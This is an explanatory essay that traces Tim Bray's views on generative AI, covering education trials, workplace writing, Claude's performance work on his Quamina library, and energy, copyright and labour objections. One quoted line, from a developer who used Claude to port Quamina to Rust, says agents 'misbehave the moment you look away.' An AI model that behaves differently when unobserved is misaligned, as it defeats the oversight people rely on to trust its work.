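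The attack by lowsong was also unfair to Bray's position. Another user, keybored, made the same charge more concisely ("So the Moderate is a Believer"), but CaptainFever, a strong supporter of AI, thought the post leaned against it. Bray agreed with Ptacek that the tools worked for programmers, but disagreed with most enthusiasts about whether they were worth the money and the emissions. He was as hostile to AI in education as any critic in the thread.

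Bray also worried that if agents do the tedious, easy work, junior developers may never get the practice that turns them into senior ones. This concern led him to discuss schools as well.

### Education

Bray's main source on education was "Teachers Are Not OK", a collection of teachers' accounts by the journalist Jason Koebler. Bray found it horrifying. Students were using genAI to avoid learning, while administrators pressed staff to use it to become more efficient. He saw no "coherent pro-genAI case" in education and, in the post's most sweeping judgement, could not believe "for a second" that the technology was anything but toxic there.

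Several readers disputed it. Mark Carroll imagined a tutor who was always available and never lost patience. He had used genAI that way to explore modern physics, though he could not entirely trust the answers. Willison thought an AI teaching assistant "wildly useful" for anyone who could use it responsibly, a condition he stressed. His example was beginners who used to give up programming over a missing semicolon. He also called genAI the world's most effective tool for cheating. On Hacker News, thadt described a high school teacher who had almost entirely removed computers from her lessons because students copied Google's AI answers.

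Later research supports the fear about homework. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and compared changes in their results as they took up AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the high school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, though the full loss took about two years to appear. The students chose when to start using AI, so other changes in their lives could explain some of the fall, but the pattern is close to what Koebler's teachers had described.

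AI does not have this effect in every setting. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without an ordinary chatbot. Those with the chatbot scored 0.27 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher on a test they took without help, and the gain remained a week later. Their essays were little better. The researchers supervised the sessions in person, which makes students much less tempted to do something else while the chatbot does the work.

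Three trials of AI tutors published in 2026 tested Carroll and Willison's idea more directly. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* covers 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Google randomly assigned half of the 48 classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly math lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the lesson, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside company wrote and ran the tests.

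Google estimates that the gain over eight weeks equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large partly because students in those countries often progress slowly, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.488 SD. Stronger students benefited more. If the relationship is linear, a student who started one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD. Google credits the teachers as much as the software.

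In the second trial, students had to ask for help themselves. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, spent two years studying remedial math sessions in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Some grades practiced on the educational website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and questions instead of answers. These grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year more than grades that kept their usual lessons, about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without the tutor.

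Carroll's tireless tutor was available as Khanmigo, at about $15 per student a year for the whole program, and 96% of the students tried it at least once. But the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Khan Academy's leadership has said the tutor was "a non-event" for most students.

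The third result was worse. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomized access to an AI tutor among 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates at a large US public university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and activity on the course website by 0.90 SD. Students who were the first in their families to attend college appeared to lose more. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the 5% level. The most likely explanation is that students used the tutor in place of other course activities that helped them more.

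A larger university trial found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), Li, Robert Bray of Northwestern University, and colleagues asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, mainly in applied science and math. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and simulations in which students interviewed imaginary clients. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 SD when they compared students. Two of the researchers had worked on an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams. A version limited to tutoring avoided that harm.

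Li and colleagues attribute their better result to the instructors' knowledge of their own students. The trial cannot confirm this, because it did not compare their tools with a standard one in the same classes, and it was too small to show which designs worked. But the studies show that Bray was wrong to rule out any good use of genAI in education. There is now a coherent case for using AI in lessons that a teacher plans, with tools that make students do the thinking. Bray's alarm about students using chatbots for homework on their own and Willison's emphasis on the word "if" have both held up much better.

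### Professional communication

Bray expected people hoping to make big money from genAI to seek it in workplace writing such as emails, sales reports and project pitches. As an example, he linked to a slide deck by Keith Riegert that included prices and discussed using the technology in book publishing. He doubted that sales at those prices could cover trillions of dollars of capex.

He also disliked the product. He had turned off Gmail's summaries of his messages, and said he would probably throw away a pitch unread if it needed summarizing or had the "colorless affectless error-prone polish" of a 2025 LLM. He suggested "TA;dr" as a successor to "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). He thought it would be "simply perverse" for everyone to use genAI to expand what they wrote and for their readers to use it to shorten what they received. The one benefit he could see was a new incentive to be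 weird, since LLMs tend to produce whatever sounds most plausible.

Bray argues from a reader's point of view, and writers may see AI prose differently. A commenter called Rob, who had trained in the arts, thought it was "Not Very Good" at best, but pointed out that many people have to work in English as a second language and feel insecure about it. For them, colorless but correct prose may be an improvement. Bray's rule of discarding AI-written messages also works only when he can recognize them, and he would never know about the ones he missed.

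Bray expected companies to try genAI for this kind of writing anyway, because billions of dollars and many management careers depended on it. The best outcome he could imagine was a financial meltdown that left a few useful products at sensible prices. He thought that in ten years or so newspapers would be writing about empty data centers and what to do with the windowless buildings, which Nicholls suggested turning into prisons.

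## Later posts on AI-written code and ethics, 2025 to 2026

Within a month of "AI Angst", Bray tried AI on a tiny real-world programming problem of his own and described the attempt in "My First GenAI Code". In 2023 he had only asked Bing a question about Go. He summed up the result as "The AI was not useless". He offered the post as an anecdote, writing that the effect of anything on programming is hard to measure, so programmers have to rely on anecdotes until they reach a consensus.

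He regretted the post within about a week. In "The Real GenAI Issue" (July 6, 2025), he called the earlier post featherweight because it ignored what AI is meant to do and what it really costs. Replies on Hacker News, mirrored by frontpage, discussed both points. A user called xg15 reasoned that companies can save on payroll only if AI creates no replacement jobs, so investors must be betting on mass unemployment. Another, majormajor, answered that a company might invest to avoid falling behind rivals who get more work out of the same payroll. A third, daxfohl, expected cheaper software to create more demand for programmers.

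Bray wrote three more posts on AI before February 2026. He opened "GenAI Predictions" by warning that he might well be completely wrong. In "Grokipedia" he described reading the article about himself in the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its chatbot, which bored him so much that he closed the page about two thirds of the way through. In "After the Bubble" he assumed there would be a crash and asked how far the damage would spread. He meant the post as a preface to the economist Paul Krugman's interview with the investor Paul Kedrosky. The post explains the fragility of AI chips and the use of special purpose vehicles, separate companies that can borrow for data centers and keep the debt off a technology company's books.

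Coding agents improved a great deal in the meantime. Willison (2026) wrote in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that the agents made frequent errors until the models of November 2025 made them dependable enough for everyday work. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) counts two more such jumps since then.

### Claude's work on Quamina

Bray's hobby project, Quamina, is a Go library that picks out events of interest from a fast stream of JSON records. A program gives Quamina patterns, such as "the status is failed", and Quamina reports which ones match each event. It combines the patterns into finite automata, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them as each character arrives. One pass through an event can test many patterns this way, whereas checking them one at a time would take longer with every pattern added.

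In mid-January 2026 Rob Sayre, whom Bray knew from work on internet standards, began sending him pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainer can accept or reject. Sayre said at once that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written much of the code. According to *Quamina + Claude, Case 1* (Bray, 2026), Sayre had Claude measure where Quamina used time and memory. Claude then suggested changes, some good and some bad, and Sayre chose among them. Bray reviewed what Sayre sent, and Sayre passed his objections back to Claude.

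The first changes were routine. When a Go slice outgrows the space reserved for it, the program has to find a larger block of memory and copy the contents into it. Claude found places where Quamina could reserve enough space from the start, or empty an old slice and reuse it. Bray knew both techniques but had missed these chances to use them.

Two later changes surprised him. Some of Quamina's automata can move from one state to another without reading a character, and the matcher needs the set of all states it can reach this way, called the epsilon closure. Bray's code computed each closure when a match first needed it, then saved a separate copy for each thread (one of several tasks running at once). Claude and Sayre pointed out that closures depend only on the patterns, not on the events. Quamina could therefore compute them once, when it built the automaton, and share them among all threads.

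The other change concerned loops. If state A leads to B and B leads back to A, a program that follows the links must track which states it has visited. Bray's code had used a set for this. The new version gives each state a number and keeps a counter that goes up with each new computation. On computation 7, the program marks A and B with a 7. When it follows the link from B back to A, it finds the 7 and stops. On computation 8, it ignores the old marks, so it never has to create or empty a set.

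Quamina already had a good set of tests, and Bray asked for benchmark results to show that the gains were real. He merged most of the changes, and Quamina became roughly twice as fast on several benchmarks of typical tasks. This is much better evidence than his 2023 trials, because anyone can run the code and measure it. But it doesn't show how much time Claude saved, since nobody did the same work without Claude. It also doesn't show what Claude would have produced without an expert choosing among its ideas.

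Bray announced the post on Mastodon (timbray, 2026). A user, tknarr, asked why the point about closures had surprised him, since it is an inherent property of such automata. Bray answered that he was surprised that Claude had noticed it and that his own code had not taken advantage of it. Tknarr also thought that experienced developers who check Claude's output will do no worse than they would alone, but that most enthusiasts send unchecked code and leave the maintainer to sort it out.

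In the second, more ambitious case, Rishi Baldawa, a former Amazon colleague, used Claude to port Quamina from the Go programming language to Rust. Baldawa knew the subject well, having taken over Quamina's ancestor after Bray left Amazon, where that system handled millions of events per second. *Quamina + Claude, Case 2* (Bray, 2026) includes Baldawa's report that the agents began to pick up open issues from the Go version and implement them "on their own". Baldawa also warned that agents don't care about anything unless people tell them to, and that even then "they'll misbehave the moment you look away".

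Bray called the results of both cases useful, but he gave no test results or speeds for the port, so his post is weaker evidence than the first. Similar ports were becoming common. Armin Ronacher, a well-known open-source programmer, describes one in *Porting MiniJinja to Go With an Agent*. In January 2026 an agent did nearly all the work in about ten hours, with around 45 minutes of Ronacher's active attention. An attempt the previous summer had been too much work for the time available.

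A port also needs maintenance. In November 2026 Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the file-transfer program curl, about new Rust versions of the program. Stenberg's team had since fixed a little over 200 bugs in the original, and none of the Rust versions had those fixes.

### Whether open-source developers should use it

Bray now accepted that LLMs could help him write software, and asked whether he should use them. A Mastodon user, linguacelta, thought he was wrong to discuss Claude's technical merits as if the ethics of using it were an open question. linguacelta referred to *"AI" is a dick move*, an essay by Baldur Bjarnason that Bray had linked to as one side of the debate. Bray replied "Fair enough" and promised to deal with the ethics in a later post.

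In that post, "Open Source and GenAI?", dated February 16, Bray (2026) agreed with Bjarnason that genAI damages the environment, is meant to put millions of people out of work and will increase inequality. He took some comfort from believing that "it basically won't work". But he thought there was a plausible case for exempting software development.

Bray argued that the world's software developers, about 21 million by an estimate from the toolmaker JetBrains, were too few to noticeably increase carbon emissions. The arithmetic mostly supports him. If each developer gave a coding agent one task a day at Bahi's estimate of 150 Wh, that would use about 1.15 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or 0.2% of what all the world's data centers used in 2025. Ten tasks a day would bring the share to 2.4%, and people who keep many agents running all day could push it much higher.

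Bray also guessed that coding models need less of the badly paid human work that companies use to refine chatbots, because compilers and tests catch many errors. He doubted that coding tools would make anyone a multibillionaire, since the market was small, the products were nearly identical, and open-source versions would soon appear. At $20 a month, 21 million subscribers would pay about $5 billion a year, which is little compared with the industry's spending. But heavy users can pay far more than $20. The same month, Willison noted that a new fast mode for Claude would cost up to $225 per million tokens of output.

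The exemption left out the people whose work the models were trained on. In *Programming Isn't Special*, the programmer who blogs as Glyph argues that programmers are artists too, and asks why so many of them accept a technology that writers, musicians and other artists are fighting. Bray did not address this in February, but by November it was the first reason he gave for refusing to use AI.

Bray was more cautious about the effect on software teams. Reviewing Sayre's changes had taken as long as reviewing code that people wrote themselves. If a project can review 20 changes a week, it will merge no more than 20 even when contributors send 100. He expected well-run projects to rely on networks of trust, and admitted that he had looked closely at Sayre's first changes because he knew Sayre was competent. Some developers were already building such networks. Willison described Vouch, a system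 by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto that restricts contributors until someone vouches for them.

Bray quoted the engineer Siddhant Khare's observation that AI makes code easier to produce but adds coordination and review work, which falls on people. He also claimed, wrongly, that every attempt to measure AI's effect on productivity had found no gain or a loss. In 2023, for example, Peng and colleagues reported an experiment in which programmers finished a set task about 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. Bray conceded that the tools had changed since the studies he had in mind.

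Bray advised companies to try LLMs on well-defined problems that are not strategically important, and to keep their usual standards for review and testing. He advised against replacing their engineering culture with "vibe coding", in which people accept AI-written code largely without reading it. He saw no reason to rush and get locked into this year's tools if next year's will be much better, as enthusiasts promise.

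A reader, Doug K, warned that models get worse when they train on their own output, and that AI-written code would bury the good human code they need. In the research he cited, the damage depended on the proportion of real to generated data. Code is also easier to filter than prose, because developers can run it and discard what fails. Coding agents kept improving during 2026, which suggests that the problem had not yet become serious.

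In the Mastodon replies to timbray (2026), PaulDavisTheFirst, who runs an open-source project, reported blocking more than a million internet addresses because programs collecting training data were overloading the project's servers. Bray hoped that such traffic would fall by an order of magnitude when the AI bubble burst. Another user asked who owns the copyright in the port. The question is difficult because a translated program normally remains subject to the original's license, while US law does not protect material that has no human author.

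A curl developer, icing, reported that LLMs were good at reviewing code and could find comments that no longer matched it, which no other tool could do. The project got these reviews for free because it was famous, and could not have afforded to pay for them. Someone else found it ironic that software engineers were worrying about jobs, since their own products had eliminated the work of people who made filing cabinets and ledgers.

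### "Can AI Be Made Ethical?"

In February Bray had consoled himself that genAI would not work, but by November he was both more impressed by it and more hostile to it. In *Can AI Be Made Ethical?*, dated November 24 and updated five days later, Bray (2026) wrote that dismissing AI's output as slop had been reasonable in 2025 but was now "not only wrong but risky". He said LLMs could write good, well-tested code faster than he could. He also called genAI "an enemy of humanity" and warned against underestimating an enemy.

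For now, he declines to use it because, he argues, AI companies take creators' work without paying, they use too much energy, and their products are weapons in a class war. When he started the essay, he thought ethical AI might be possible after the bubble, but by the end he could not see how.

Bray thinks the payment problem is the one governments might fix. His model is ASCAP and BMI, two American organizations that collect fees when radio stations and others play music in public, and share out the money. He wonders whether an LLM could list the sources behind each answer, so that their creators would get a royalty whenever someone paid for it. (He writes that the music fees go to record companies, but ASCAP and BMI pay songwriters and music publishers.)

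Bray thinks this might work because Google's AI answers link to sources, and the links he followed seemed accurate. But those links identify the pages Google retrieved for the answer, not whose work the model was trained on. A company could easily record which pages it retrieved and pay their owners, but tracing an answer back through training is much harder. Bray admits that this tracing may be impossible, and says that in that case there are no ethical uses of AI.

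That conclusion is too strong. ASCAP and BMI sell blanket licenses and have long divided the money partly by sampling what stations play, so a fund for creators could also work from estimates. The larger problem may be how little each creator would get. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for 1,000 answers, and a tenth of the fee goes to creators. If each answer draws on five sources, each source earns 0.04 cents per answer, and a page that contributed to 100,000 answers would earn $40.

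Companies might also refuse to join. Bray calls their legal position extremely weak, but in June 2025 two federal judges ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. Anthropic still agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies.

### The energy objection

Bray quotes an MIT scientist's estimate from February 2025 that data centers use 4–5% of US electricity, up from 1–2%. He calls this 4–5% of America's "energy load", which overstates it because electricity is only part of the energy Americans use. The figure also covers all data centers, including those that run email, video and online shops.

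Hacker News users had argued over this distinction in July 2025, in response to "The Real GenAI Issue". One of them, shawndrost, cited a US government report that data centers' share of electricity rose from about 1.5% in 2014 to 4.4% in 2023. Ptacek replied that LLMs could not have caused most of that rise, because ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. Shawndrost answered that the concern was the building boom since about 2022, which was mostly for LLMs. Both were right, so in comparing with the past, Bray blames AI for a good deal of growth that came before it.

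The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives a better idea of how much AI is adding to electricity demand. Data centers of all kinds used about 485 TWh worldwide in 2025, as Enlit World reported in April 2026 in "AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds". That is between 1% and 2% of the world's electricity. In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA projects that data centers will use 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030". AI would add about 386 TWh a year to what AI facilities already used in 2025, and that increase alone would be nearly two fifths of data centers' total use in 2030.

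Bray says the graphs he has seen show a "scary exponential curve". The IEA's projection amounts to about 16% growth a year. Shawndrost assumed 20% for the United States and calculated that by 2040 its data centers would need as much electricity as the whole country used in 2023. The IEA expects shortages of grid connections, memory and power equipment to limit growth, and some planned data centers will never open.

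The effect on the climate depends on where the electricity comes from. Gas-fired power stations emit roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If gas supplied all 1,000 TWh in 2030, the world's data centers would emit about 400 million tonnes that year, around 1% of current energy emissions. At that rate they would take two and a half years to emit one of the "gigatons" that Bray wrote about in 2025. This is a real setback when emissions need to fall, but AI is a much smaller part of the problem than his language suggests.

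Dennis Doubleday, who commented on the essay, suggested licensing only data centers that run on renewable energy, since many are in open country with room for solar panels. This would answer much of Bray's objection if the data centers paid for new supply rather than taking clean power from other users.

Bray had hoped that companies could reduce genAI's energy use by sharing the training of large open models. He gave up on the idea when he read that inference accounts for 80–90% of the energy LLMs use, because sharing could then save 20% at most. He allows that he may be wrong about energy if genAI catches on only in programming, mathematics and a few other fields, because its energy use might then be manageable. This is close to the exemption he proposed for programmers in February.

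### Class conflict and his refusal

Bray's third objection is that AI companies want to replace hundreds of millions of knowledge workers, and that the profits will go to people who are already extremely rich. He repeats his 2023 complaint about the underpaid workers who correct the models' output. He sees his own profession "getting savaged", with hundreds of thousands of layoffs, though he does not show how many AI caused. He also returns to his worry in "AI Angst" that young people may never develop judgment if AI does all the easy work.

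He concedes that politics could prove him wrong. Recent elections in Brazil, Serbia and the United States might be the start of a move toward Scandinavian-style social democracy, or governments might restrict AI until companies deal with his objections. Better models would not help, because a more capable AI can replace more people.

*Histomat of F/OSS* raises many of the same concerns as Bray but argues that people should reclaim LLMs instead of rejecting them, because the real problems are power and the lack of consent. It points to Apertus, a fully open model from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Such a model could address Bray's complaints about ownership and perhaps about creators' rights, but it would still use energy and could still replace workers.

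In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) reject any middle ground between recognizing AI's harms and making room for responsible use. Bray took roughly that middle position in February. He has since moved much closer to Bender's position, but he thinks far more highly of what the programs can do than she and Muldowney, who still call them "synthetic text extruding machines".

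When Bray wrote the essay, he needed fuzz tests for a tokenizer, a component that splits text into meaningful units. Fuzz tests feed a program large amounts of odd or random input to see whether it fails. He wanted to write the tokenizer himself because that part was fun, but he expected to spend days on test code that was "both boring and complicated" and wished a computer would write it. He still would not open a Claude account, which he said "would feel icky", though nine months earlier he had merged Claude's code into Quamina.
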